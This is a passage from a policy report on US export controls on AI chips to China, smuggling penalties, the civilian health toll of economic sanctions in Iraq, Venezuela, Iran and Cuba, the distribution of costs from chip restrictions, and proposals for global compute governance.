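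The approved chips would provide between 880,000 and 1.17 million H100e, since each H200 counts as one H100e and the most powerful chip that BIS will consider licensing counts as about 1.33 (21,000 ÷ 15,800). Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e. If that is about right, BIS approved more computing power in six months than smugglers had delivered in several years, although the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100e, is more than BIS approved.

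But very few of the approved chips had reached China by the summer. In May 2026, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but had received none. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported that Kessler had told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The smuggled chips are already running in Chinese data centres, so they have almost certainly added far more to China's compute than the licensed ones.

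The Trump administration's main defence is that these chips are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). BIS also requires sellers to show, among other things, that exports will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The government also planned to collect a 25% fee on the sales. Nvidia says that the licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Commerce says in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) that its January 2026 rule imposed significant national security requirements.

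McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list, and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had objected when President Trump first announced the sales. In a letter described in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he argued that the efficiency of each chip is the wrong measure because progress in AI depends on total computing power. He also disputed the claim that Huawei was catching up, saying its recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies.

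Moolenaar has the better argument about the age of the chips. American companies still use the H200, and a Chinese developer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. The limit on volume is a more serious defence, since BIS had approved only about a quarter of what companies wanted. But 880,000 chips is a lot for a country that had about 2 million H100e in total. The government also deserves little credit for how few were shipped, because its licences permitted the sales. Nvidia's decision to stop, and probably Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips, did more to limit shipments.

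The effectiveness of the conditions also depends on how well buyers are checked. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, says that two companies named in Nvidia's applications are fronts for smuggling. *New York Times* reporters found empty offices at both companies' addresses, according to Freedom Bunker. It is unclear whether BIS approved any sales through them.

### What penalty would remove the profit

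Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $10 million and resells them in China for 1.5 to 2 times as much, the range Epoch AI suggests. Ignoring transport and other costs, the profit is $5 million to $10 million. If the smuggler has a 10% chance of getting caught on each deal, it will get away with nine out of ten on average, so the fine for the tenth has to cancel the profit on all ten. The necessary fine is therefore the profit on one deal divided by the chance of getting caught.

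The fine can be smaller if the authorities also confiscate the servers or the money from selling them. For example, a smuggler might buy servers for $10 million per deal, resell them for 1.5 times that price, and have a 25% chance of getting caught each time. Three successful deals earn a profit of $15 million. The fourth loses the $10 million paid for the servers, so a fine of $5 million removes the remaining profit.

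| Chance of getting caught | Fine needed, resale at 1.5 times | Fine needed, resale at 2 times | With confiscation, resale at 1.5 times | With confiscation, resale at 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $100 million | $35 million | $80 million |
| 25% | $20 million | $40 million | $5 million | $20 million |

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). For these servers that is $20 million, if officials go by the price the smuggler paid. At a 25% chance of getting caught, this is enough if the authorities also confiscate the goods. Without confiscation, it is enough only at the lower resale price. At a 10% chance it is never enough, even if officials value the deal at the Chinese price, which would raise the maximum to between $30 million and $40 million.

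David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, asked Congress for higher maximums for this reason. He compared the current limit with the one for arms exports, which he put at about $1.2 million per transaction. That comparison helps his case only for small deals, because BIS can already fine a violator twice the value of the deal, which is more than $1.2 million for any deal above $600,000. The problem is more serious for large deals, where a higher fixed sum would make little difference and Congress would have to raise the multiple.

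The detection rate also overstates a smuggler's risk, because officials don't punish every violation they discover. If they punish only half, a 25% detection rate becomes a 12.5% chance of a penalty. The fine needed to deter smuggling without confiscation then doubles, to between $40 million and $80 million. When officials set aside an important case for diplomatic or commercial reasons, it affects other smugglers' calculations in the same way as a fall in detection.

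Fines also deter only those who can pay them. A shell company with no assets can ignore a $20 million penalty, so prosecutors pursue the people behind it. A conviction can mean up to 20 years in prison, which is a much stronger deterrent for anyone American or allied police can arrest.

A server maker is easier to deter than a broker because it usually earns only its normal margin on a diverted sale, and because it has a business to lose. At a 10% margin, it would make $1 million on the same $10 million of servers, and the existing maximum penalty of $20 million would cancel out that profit even if the chance of getting caught were only 5%. BIS can therefore get more from its limited staff by making manufacturers and large distributors responsible for checking their customers than by chasing each reseller, as long as those companies believe BIS will penalise them when they fail to check.

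## Counting the harm to civilians

Penalties heavy enough to make companies check their customers can also make those companies give up lawful trade. Suppose a bank earns $500 for handling a payment for medicine and estimates a one-in-5,000 chance of being fined $3 million for it. The expected fine is $600, so the bank does better by refusing the payment. If enough banks refuse, hospitals in the sanctioned country can't pay for medicine that the sanctions allow them to buy. A legal exemption for medicine does little to prevent this overcompliance.

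### How sanctions make people ill

Sanctions would damage health even if every bank read the rules correctly. When a country exports less, its government has less revenue to spend on clinics, vaccines and clean water, and the country earns less foreign currency to import medicine, food and spare parts. Aid organisations may struggle to bring in money and equipment, either because the rules forbid it or because their suppliers fear that they do. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) describe these routes in *The Lancet Global Health*. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2019), in *Sanctioned to Death?*, add that private care becomes too expensive for many people, failing sewage systems spread infections, and desperate workers take more dangerous jobs. Most of these routes start with a loss of export income, which chip controls do not cause.

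Cuba shows how several of these problems combine. *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba* (Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 200 foreign banks and financial institutions have stopped dealing with Cuba since January 2021, when the United States named it a state sponsor of terrorism. One Swiss bank paid a $3 million fine in 2024. American companies may sell medicines to Cuba under licence, but the US government rarely grants one. Foreign companies may not sell Cuba equipment with 10% or more American components, which rules out many ventilators, infusion pumps and dialysis machines. Two of the paper's four authors work at institutes in Havana, and much of their information comes from a Cuban government report to the UN.

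### The dispute over child deaths in Iraq

The most famous claim about the harm sanctions do to civilians is that those on Iraq killed half a million children. The claim was plausible at the time because Iraq had imported about 70% of its food before the embargo, and bombing in 1991 had badly damaged its electricity, water and sewage systems.

The figure comes from a survey that Unicef, the UN children's agency, ran in 1999. Interviewers asked women when each of their children was born and when any had died, which lets demographers calculate death rates for past years. Unicef supervised the work directly in the Kurdish north, but Saddam Hussein's government supplied the interviewers in the centre and south, where most Iraqis lived.

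For the centre and south, the survey showed deaths before the age of five rising from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Even if the data had been sound, this figure would have measured the gap between the survey's results and a projected improvement, including deaths caused by the war and by the Iraqi government, rather than the number of children killed by sanctions.

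Other researchers reached very different totals. *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (Dyson, 2006) and *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) collect them.

| Estimate | Period | Excess deaths under age five | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1992 | January–August 1991 | 46,900 | Its own household survey |
| Letter to *The Lancet*, 1995 | Since the sanctions began | 567,000 | A small survey in Baghdad |
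| Ali, Blacker and Jones, 2003 | 1991–98 | 380,000–480,000 | Unicef's 1999 survey |
| Working group of the Volcker inquiry, 2005 | 1991–96 | 45,000–68,000 | Iraq's 1997 census |
| Dyson, 2006 | 1991–2003 | 670,000–880,000 | Mainly the 1991 and 1999 surveys |

The choice of baseline explains some of the spread. Ali, Blacker and Jones estimated 380,000 by assuming mortality would otherwise have stayed level and 480,000 by assuming it would have kept falling. But most of the disagreement is about whether to believe the 1999 survey.

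Dyson and Cetorelli argue that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 survey. Three large surveys after the 2003 invasion, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, also collected birth histories. All three put child mortality in 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000, less than a third of the 1999 survey's rate, and none shows a large, lasting rise after 1990. In 2009 the UN quietly raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy for 2000–2005 from 57 years to 70.

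The 1995 estimate in the table was also a precedent. The government had supplied the field staff for the survey behind it. When researchers returned to the same women in 1996 and 1997 with foreign supervisors and Jordanian interviewers, they could not confirm many of the recorded deaths, some of which had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

The best defence of the 1999 data came from Dyson himself in 2006, when he argued that the survey was of fair quality and broadly agreed with the 1991 survey. The organisers of the 2004 survey had suspected that their interviewers were missing many deaths, and had sent them back to every household. An expert panel appointed by Unicef had found no problems with the 1999 survey. In 2007 Blacker, Ali and Jones rejected the criticism of it based on the 1997 census, whose data had serious errors.

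These objections were reasonable when the only contrary evidence was a poor census and one doubtful survey, but they are much weaker now. For 131 to be the true rate, women in three separate surveys would have had to fail to report about two-thirds of the children who died. Dyson changed his mind, and he and Cetorelli now call the deception "beyond doubt". Rigging is by far the most likely explanation, but "beyond doubt" goes slightly too far, because they do not know whether officials altered the answers in the field or during data entry, and Unicef has not released the data that might settle the question.

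The later surveys leave open the possibility that sanctions harmed civilians. They found a slight rise in child deaths around 1991, and they provide little information about hunger, poverty or adult deaths. Child mortality in Iraq also fell much more slowly than in neighbouring countries from the early 1980s, and by 2010–15 it was about twice as high as theirs. The embargo may have caused some of this lost progress. In evidence to Britain's Iraq Inquiry in 2010, Tony Blair equated a rate of 130 per 1,000 with about 90,000 deaths a year, which implies roughly 700,000 births a year. If child mortality was 40 per 1,000 with sanctions and would have been 30 without them, the difference would be 7,000 deaths a year, or more than 80,000 over twelve years. No survey can rule out a loss of that size, because it depends on what child mortality would have been without sanctions.

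Dyson and Cetorelli attribute only a very small part of Iraq's troubles to the sanctions. Their mortality data can't support a judgement that broad, because a food ration and growing oil smuggling may have kept children alive even as the country became much poorer.

### The worldwide estimate

The dispute over Iraq has made reviewers more careful. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023), a review for the World Health Organization, examined 185 publications. Only 31 estimated impact, and the reviewers set aside four of those because of doubts about Iraqi data. Of the remaining 27 studies, 21 consistently found harm. Most had several possible sources of bias, however, and counting studies doesn't measure how large the harm is.

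Rodríguez and colleagues tried to measure this harm worldwide, using death rates by age in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. They estimate that unilateral sanctions caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a 95% confidence interval of 367,838 to 760,677. By "unilateral" they mean imposed by the United States or the EU without parallel UN sanctions on the same country. Their estimate is over five times the number of battle deaths in those years, and similar to some estimates of war deaths that include civilians.

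The difficulty is that countries under sanctions are often in trouble already. Many have had a coup, a war or a mismanaged economy, any of which can raise death rates. Rodríguez and colleagues tackled this in several ways:

- They compared each country with itself over time, adjusting for changes that affected all countries in a given year.
- They gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones in income, schooling, democracy and similar characteristics.
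- They checked whether death rates started to rise before the sanctions did, and found no significant sign of it.
- They looked for differences in exposure to sanctions that had nothing to do with health, using votes in the UN General Assembly. Governments that vote unlike the United States and Europe are more likely to face unilateral sanctions, but their votes should not affect anyone's health directly.

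Sanctions were associated with an increase of about 9% in deaths among children under five and 2% among people aged 60 to 80. Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6% in the first three years, 9% in the next three and 11% after that. The margins of error for these figures overlap heavily, so it is less certain that the effect grew over time than that sanctions caused harm.

The voting test is the most ambitious of these checks and the easiest to question, because a government that breaks with Washington often changes its economic policy as well, and bad economic policy can kill people without any sanctions. The authors report that their main result holds in most versions of the model that account for trade and economic policy. But for unilateral sanctions, the voting test showed significant effects only among newborns and infants. Evidence for the deaths of older children and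 adults, which make up a large part of the total, comes from the other methods.

Gutmann and colleagues provide some independent support. They found that life expectancy fell when the UN or the United States imposed sanctions but not when they only threatened them, as one would expect if the sanctions themselves do the damage. American sanctions also had a smaller effect in countries farther from the United States.

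The two studies reach different results on UN sanctions, though. Rodríguez and colleagues found no detectable effect on mortality in any age group. Gutmann and colleagues, who also reweighted unsanctioned countries to resemble sanctioned ones, found that UN sanctions reduced life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years and American sanctions by only 0.4 to 0.5. In *Beyond national resilience*, a letter that otherwise supports the *Lancet* study, Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) point out this conflict and call for a proper comparison. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Gutmann and colleagues' data end in 2012 and so give more weight to the sweeping UN embargoes of the 1990s. Rodríguez and colleagues also warn that their result does not rule out a substantial effect of UN sanctions.

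The worldwide total also depends on a rather crude measure of exposure. In the main analysis a country is either under sanctions or not, and the calculation applies the same percentage increases to every country under unilateral sanctions, whether it faces a full embargo or a few narrow measures. The paper attributes 3.6% of all deaths in sanctioned countries to the sanctions, which implies that about 15.7 million people die each year in those countries, more than a quarter of the world's total. Reclassifying one very populous country under light sanctions could therefore change the result by tens of thousands of deaths, and the confidence interval does not allow for this.

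The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank that opposes broad sanctions, paid for the research, and Rodríguez has been an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. The researchers have published their data, so others can check the work. On present evidence, broad economic sanctions probably kill people, especially infants. The estimate of half a million deaths a year comes from one model and could be much too high or much too low.

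### Venezuela, Iran and Cuba

Results for single countries are even more sensitive to assumptions about what would have happened without sanctions. Venezuela's income per person fell by 72% between 2012 and 2020, but the first broad American financial sanctions came in August 2017. Weisbrot and the economist Jeffrey Sachs once attributed more than 40,000 deaths in 2017 and 2018 to the sanctions. *Revisiting the evidence*, published by the Brookings Institution, rejected the estimate because its method could not separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the steep decline already under way.

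The same problem can hide harm. A Venezuelan consultancy, Anova, reported in 2021 that imports of food and medicine had improved after the sanctions. *Sanctions and Imports of Essential Goods* (Rodríguez, 2022) found that Anova had left out about four-fifths of the country's food imports and had extended the earlier decline as a straight line in dollars, which eventually falls below zero. Actual imports can't be negative, so they were bound to look better than this forecast. Economists still disagree about how much of Venezuela's collapse came before the sanctions. *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse* (Rodríguez, 2026) says that those who blame earlier policies ignore the effect of oil prices.

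*Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (Majdzadeh 2026) notes that Iranian life expectancy shows no clear break when sanctions changed, despite decades of pressure. A 20-year study of 28 health indicators, which Majdzadeh co-wrote, likewise found no clear effect on many major causes of death, but it did find repeated problems with the supply and cost of medicines and with interrupted treatment. Families and hospitals may have absorbed much of the damage, or it may be too small or too slow to stand out in national figures.

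Infant mortality in Cuba rose from 4.0 per 1,000 births in 2018 to 9.9 in 2025, but the causes are disputed. Main, Sammut and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 1,800 fewer babies would have died if the rate had not changed. Their CEPR report, *US Sanctions and the Sharp Rise in Infant Mortality in Cuba*, which Weisbrot co-wrote, says that the tightening of American sanctions since 2017 is very likely the main cause of Cuba's wider crisis. 14ymedio's *The Rise in Infant Mortality in Cuba Is the Fault of the Embargo* objects that the report ignores the government's decision to move money from health care to building tourist hotels.

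Main and colleagues cite the *Lancet* study in support, but an 11% rise would only take Cuban infant mortality from 4.0 to about 4.4, which is too little to explain the increase. The study also can't capture the effect of tightening sanctions, because it measures only whether a country is under sanctions, and Cuba has been since the 1960s. Main and colleagues also cite research on recessions in developing countries, from which they derive an expected rise of 4.5 infant deaths per 1,000 births. That figure is an average for countries where infant mortality usually starts far higher, so it makes little sense to add it to Cuba's 4.0. Sanctions probably caused a substantial part of the increase, but nobody has shown how much.

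The harm to Cubans in 2026 is easier to trace to American policy. In January the United States threatened tariffs on any country that supplied Cuba with oil, which the island needs to generate electricity. By March more than 96,000 Cubans were waiting for surgery, and nurses were keeping babies alive with hand-pumped ventilators during power cuts, according to Common Dreams' *'No Patient Deserves This'*. In June Cuban state media reported disrupted kidney dialysis and a higher risk of death for children with cancer, according to AP's *Cuba quantifies impact of US oil blockade on children's health* (2026). In November YAC News' *Cuba's hospitals ration care as U.S. widens sanctions* (2026) reported that over 100,000 people were waiting for surgery and 3.5 million faced water shortages.

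Many of these figures come from Cuba's government, which wants the sanctions lifted, as Iraq's did, and some of them conflict. Escobedo and colleagues report that survival from childhood cancer fell from 75% to 60%, while UN experts quoted in IBTimes UK's *'One Meal a Day'* say it fell from 85% to 65%. Escobedo and colleagues also give a death rate for children under five of 8.3 per 1,000, which is lower than their rate for infants alone. The two rates can't describe the same year, because children under five include infants. But Cuba has long been proud of its low infant mortality, so it has less reason than Iraq had to exaggerate the rise.

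### Who loses inside the country

Shortages do the most damage to people who have no savings, foreign currency or official connections. Among the studies that Rodríguez (2022) summarises, one found that sanctions raise a country's Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality from 0 to 100, by 1.7 points. Another found that the share of rural Iranian households at risk of food insecurity rose from 25.2% to 29.2% between 2017 and 2019, while the urban share rose from 8.8% to 11.2%. Gutmann and colleagues found that women's life expectancy fell more than men's. They suggest that families short of money spend it first on medical care for the men, who usually earn most of the income.

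Rulers can protect themselves better than civilians can, because they decide who may import scarce goods and who receives them. Iraq's government began rationing food to every household in September 1990. The ration probably saved many lives, but it also made nearly every family depend on the government for basic food, which gave them a strong reason not to oppose it. Meanwhile, the government was earning billions of dollars from illicit oil sales and kickbacks. In Cuba, a military-linked conglomerate called GAESA controls large parts of tourism, retail and finance, according to IBTimes UK. The US government says it aims its measures at businesses like these, but an organisation that controls much of the economy can often pass its losses on to customers and employees.

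Sanctions can also make a government more violent. A study of human rights abuses, summarized by Rodríguez, found that the most severe UN sanctions raised the probability of repression from 5% to 25%. This weakens the argument that hardship will lead people to force a change of policy, because people under sanctions may be poorer, more dependent on the state and more afraid of it.

### Relief programmes and exemptions

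Oil-for-Food was the largest attempt to relieve civilians without lifting an embargo. The Security Council approved it in April 1995, but negotiations with Iraq took so long that the first food did not arrive until March 1997 and the first medicine until May. Council members could also put orders on hold, and Global Policy Forum, which monitors the UN, complained in 2002 that the United States was responsible for almost all of these holds, which delayed repairs to water and electricity systems. It also calculated that less than $200 worth of goods per person had arrived each year. That was little to live on, but it was substantial relative to Iraq's national income, which was about $1,070 per person in 2000, according to World Bank figures that Dyson cites.

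The programme increased food rations, and Dyson describes limited improvement in living conditions between 1998 and 2001. It's hard to say how many lives it saved. Later surveys show neither a huge rise in child deaths before it began nor a dramatic fall afterwards, although critics had used the 1999 survey to argue that it had failed. Its main advantage was that companies selling wheat or antibiotics knew that the sale was lawful and that they would be paid, because the UN held Iraq's oil money. Few exemptions since then have offered sellers that certainty.

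Governments have mostly turned to targeted sanctions instead, which should do less harm because they leave most trade alone. UN sanctions, most of which have been targeted in recent decades, have had no detectable effect on mortality, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Narrow measures can still do serious local damage. A 2010 American law led buyers to boycott minerals that financed armed groups in eastern Congo. Infant deaths in villages near the affected mines then rose by over 140%, according to a study that Gutmann and colleagues cite. Local families had used income from the mines to pay for health care.

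In December 2022 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, a standing humanitarian exemption from the asset freezes in its sanctions regimes. Aid organisations no longer have to ask permission for each payment that might benefit a person or body on a UN list. The US Treasury added similar exemptions to many of its own programmes that month. But the resolution does not lift UN bans on particular goods, so aid agencies in North Korea still need approval to import many kinds of equipment. It also can't make a bank accept a payment or replace a country's lost export income.

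Cuba's fuel shortage shows another weakness in exemptions that list only food and medicine. A hospital can't use an imported dialysis machine during a 20-hour power cut, and vaccines spoil without refrigeration. An exemption that protected health care would also have to cover fuel, spare parts and at least one bank willing to handle the payments. Majdzadeh recommends monitoring medicine stocks, delayed orders, bank refusals and interrupted treatment while sanctions are in force. Officials could then correct problems before they appear in the death rate, and would rely less on the target government's own mortality figures.

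## Working out who pays for chip restrictions

The costs of chip restrictions fall first on chip companies, AI developers, data centres and the banks that lend to them, whereas broad sanctions hit ordinary households. Some of them can pass their losses on, and a few outsiders make money from the restrictions. This affects enforcement because whoever loses most has the strongest reason to get the rules changed.

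### What Nvidia has lost

Nvidia's largest one-off loss came in April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, the weakened chip it sold to China. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, and another $2.5 billion of H20s it could not ship that quarter. Adding the two would overstate the loss. For example, if chips that cost $1 billion to make would have sold for $2.5 billion, losing the sale costs the company $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion is the write-off and $1.5 billion is profit it never earned.

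Nvidia recovered little of that business. It sold some of the leftover H20s outside China in the following quarter, according to Fortune (2025), but Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports only about $60 million in revenue from the H20 licences granted in August 2025.

Nvidia has grown so fast that it barely needs the Chinese market. If it had shipped every H20 it planned to in early 2025, those chips would have made up about 15% of that quarter's revenue. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. That was about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. The Energy Mag reports that after the H20 controls, the top revenue goal for executives' bonuses fell automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion. Nvidia then took in $215.9 billion, more than the original goal.

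The November 2026 rule on renting could cost more. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch, reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. It also reports that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the rule would have no effect because of the backlog of orders. The two claims are compatible if other customers buy the chips that Chinese-linked data centres would have taken. Nvidia would then lose revenue only once supply caught up with demand, and nobody knows when that will be.

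The US government takes a share of the licensed sales by charging a 25% tariff on H200s when they enter the United States from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. If customs officers value the chips at their sale price, $2.4 billion of sales would yield about $600 million, more than twice the 2026 budget of the bureau that enforces the controls. Nvidia could afford to absorb the tariff, because it keeps about $75 of every $100 in sales after production costs and would still keep $50. But it may also be able to charge Chinese customers more.

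### Large and small Chinese developers

Chinese companies paid heavily for the chips they were allowed to buy. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. That is roughly $82,000 per H100 equivalent, when a Californian dealer was paying about $35,000 for an H100. The H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than this comparison suggests, but it was a very expensive way to buy compute for training.

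Large companies have had more ways to get computing power. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, rents from two of the biggest data-centre borrowers in Asia-Pacific, and Alibaba rented from Megaspeed in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'*. Leases like these require a tenant that banks will trust for years, which rules out most universities and start-ups. The Standard reports that several major Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

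Part of the burden on Chinese developers comes from their own government. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 chips at even $20,000 each would be worth $12 billion, five times its licensed sales for the quarter. But if it is roughly right, Chinese developers are going without chips that the American rules would let them have.

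The limits on renting reduce the large companies' advantage but don't remove it. These companies lose the most compute, but they also have their own data centres in China and first claim on any chips Beijing lets in. A university that needs a few dozen chips is far below the new threshold of about 750 H100e, though a cautious data-centre operator may still turn it away. Mid-sized developers such as Moonshot look worst placed, because they need thousands of chips and rent most of them.

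Users are harmed when developers ration access, as Moonshot did when it stopped taking new subscribers. Company losses are a poor measure of this harm, because a hospital, laboratory or small business usually needs to run an existing model, which takes far less compute than training a new one. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies, told CNA he expects the new rule to affect firms that rent from an American cloud provider less than it affects research institutes and telecoms companies in Singapore that want to own their chips.

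### Data centres and banks in third countries

The AI Diffusion Rule would have spread the burden across far more countries. It capped chip exports to about 120 of them, which would have gone without any chips they wanted beyond their caps. Countries and companies that accepted security conditions would in return have had access to large clusters of advanced chips, according to a summary by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The government never enforced the rule, so we can only guess how much these countries would have lost.

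Its replacement puts most of the burden on Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and favours some buyers because of their nationality. An American company's data centre in Malaysia is exempt, while a Malaysian company with equally good security has to apply for a licence. The five countries hold about 7–9% of the world's working data-centre capacity, according to DBS research cited in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Analysts at CGS International, cited in the same article, expect the large American cloud companies to benefit.

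How much each country loses depends on how much of its data centre capacity has Chinese tenants. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports estimates by the bank Natixis that 32% of operating capacity in the four Asian countries has Chinese owners or tenants. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand but about 15% in Singapore. These estimates are rough because some tenants are unidentified. If all of them were Chinese, the overall share would be 63%. Natixis did not include Brazil.

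Malaysia has the most to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia's billing figures overstate Singapore's exposure. The company billed $10.1 billion of sales there in one quarter of 2025, but Fortune (2025) reports that these goods almost always went elsewhere, and that American customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre chips billed to Singapore.

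Banks carry much of the risk. Borrowers have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans for data centres in the region since 2023, and Natixis traces 31% of the lending to Southeast Asian banks. Chinese banks provided 12%, or about $6 billion, but that understates their exposure, because 15 of them pledged $18.9 billion towards a single ByteDance loan for data centres there.

Losing one large customer can make these projects unprofitable. Natixis cites an estimate that a cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips bought mostly with debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. Suppose a cluster is in use 95% of the time and one Chinese company accounts for a fifth of that use. If the company leaves, use falls to 76% and the cluster starts losing money.

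The rule has already held up one large project in Indonesia. Zankore, a cloud company that Nvidia is helping to develop, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but has not drawn on it. According to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, Zankore's lenders want to know whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia. Natixis is one of those lenders, so it has a stake in the market it is analysing.

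Singapore's Keppel expects no significant effect on its data centres, and a Macquarie analyst predicts a slowdown rather than a halt. Operators whose space is in short supply can replace Chinese tenants, so the losses should fall mostly on those that borrowed to build for Chinese customers.

The rule also affects companies with no obvious connection to smuggling. It limits which firms can have advanced chips made without a separate licence, and Holland & Knight warn that Israeli chip designers will face immediate disruption unless the US government has already approved them.

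### What the brokers earn

Middlemen earn the markup on a smuggled chip only because the restriction exists. Epoch AI lists one deal in which middlemen bought about 2,000 chips for around $50 million and resold them for $103 million, and another in which they bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and resold them for $230 million. Those are markups of about $26,500 and $10,400 a chip. If these markups are typical, and if smugglers moved about 466,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, which is Epoch AI's median estimate, middlemen took between roughly $5 billion and $12 billion, before paying for transport, shell companies and lost shipments.

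Iraq earned about as much illicitly under UN sanctions, but that money went to the government the sanctions were supposed to weaken. In the chip trade, Chinese companies pay the markup on smuggled chips, which adds to the burden on the target but also finances the next shipment. Nvidia loses nothing on a smuggled chip, because it is usually first sold at the normal price to a buyer that appears lawful.

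### How the losers push back

A restriction can be worth more than it costs and still lack defenders. Suppose that each year a control costs one company $10 billion and gives 340 million Americans added security that each values at $50, for a total of $17 billion. The company could justify spending $100 million a year on lobbying against the control, but no citizen has reason to spend more than $50 defending it, or even to learn what the rule says.

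The H200 decision fits this pattern. The Trump administration opened the Chinese market to these chips in January 2026 after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to The Standard. Other American buyers had enough at stake to want protection, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave it to them by making exporters certify that sales to China would not delay any American customer's order. The tariff gives the government a small financial interest in letting sales continue.

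The November rule went against the same company's interests, which suggests that a scandal can outweigh lobbying for a while. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell sent a letter accusing the Commerce Department of delaying action on Megaspeed, citing reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The department announced the rule the next day. It had surely been preparing the rule before her letter, but by then the affair had turned a benefit spread thinly across many people into a political issue.

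The scandal has also changed what Nvidia stands to lose. Tom's Hardware reports that both houses of Congress are investigating and that the credit rating agency S&P may downgrade the company, partly because of the diversion allegations. Licensed sales to China are only 2% of Nvidia's revenue, so strict compliance is now probably more profitable. Nvidia has created three senior compliance posts and told its smaller cloud customers to keep Chinese clients below half of their business. A Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* predicts that Nvidia will gradually lose its competitive edge because of such self-imposed limits.

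Banks now have a similar reason to help. Some may refuse to release money for chips until the borrower shows them an American licence. A proposed $300 million loan, for a data centre in Thailand that would serve Tencent, would fall due at once if the United States put Tencent on a restricted list. A lender with hundreds of millions at risk will probably check a tenant's ownership more carefully than an understaffed government agency can. The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers later, so lenders have reason to keep checking after making the loan.

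Host governments face the opposite incentive. Malaysia would bear most of the cost of turning Chinese tenants away, while the security benefit would go mainly to the United States.

### States with few chips under a worldwide limit

The burden of a worldwide compute limit on a state with few chips would depend on what the limit covers. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" that could combine caps on training runs with licences, export controls and quotas on chip production.

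A cap on large training runs would barely affect such a state at first. The paper mentions 10²⁵ operations as one possible initial ceiling. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 1.2 × 10²² operations a year, so a training run would need about 800 H100s for a full year to reach the ceiling.

However, the ceiling would probably have to fall. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, and suggest that an expert panel revise the ceiling regularly. If the compute needed halved every year and the ceiling fell with it, 100 H100s could reach the ceiling after three years. A small state might therefore sign a treaty aimed at the largest developers and soon find its own universities covered, so its seat on the panel would matter more to it than the initial ceiling.

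Production quotas would hurt sooner because they make chips scarce for everyone. If a quota halved output and the price doubled, a country with a fixed budget would get half as many chips. Chipmakers could profit from the quota, as oil exporters can from cutting production, because they would take in the same revenue while making half as many chips.

A treaty could compensate poorer states by giving them part of the quota, which they could use or sell. If they sold it, their governments would receive the windfall that would otherwise go to chipmakers. But wealthy developers would probably buy most of the permits, so poorer states would gain more money than compute. Spreading the chips across many small sites would make them easier to divert.

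Another option is a shared international data centre, where researchers from any member state could apply for time. It would be easier to inspect than scattered chips, but someone would have to decide which projects get time, and the host country could cut off other members. Subsidising poorer states' use of finished models would be cheaper, but it would leave them even more dependent. In June 2026, for example, allied businesses lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models when an American order led the company to switch them off.

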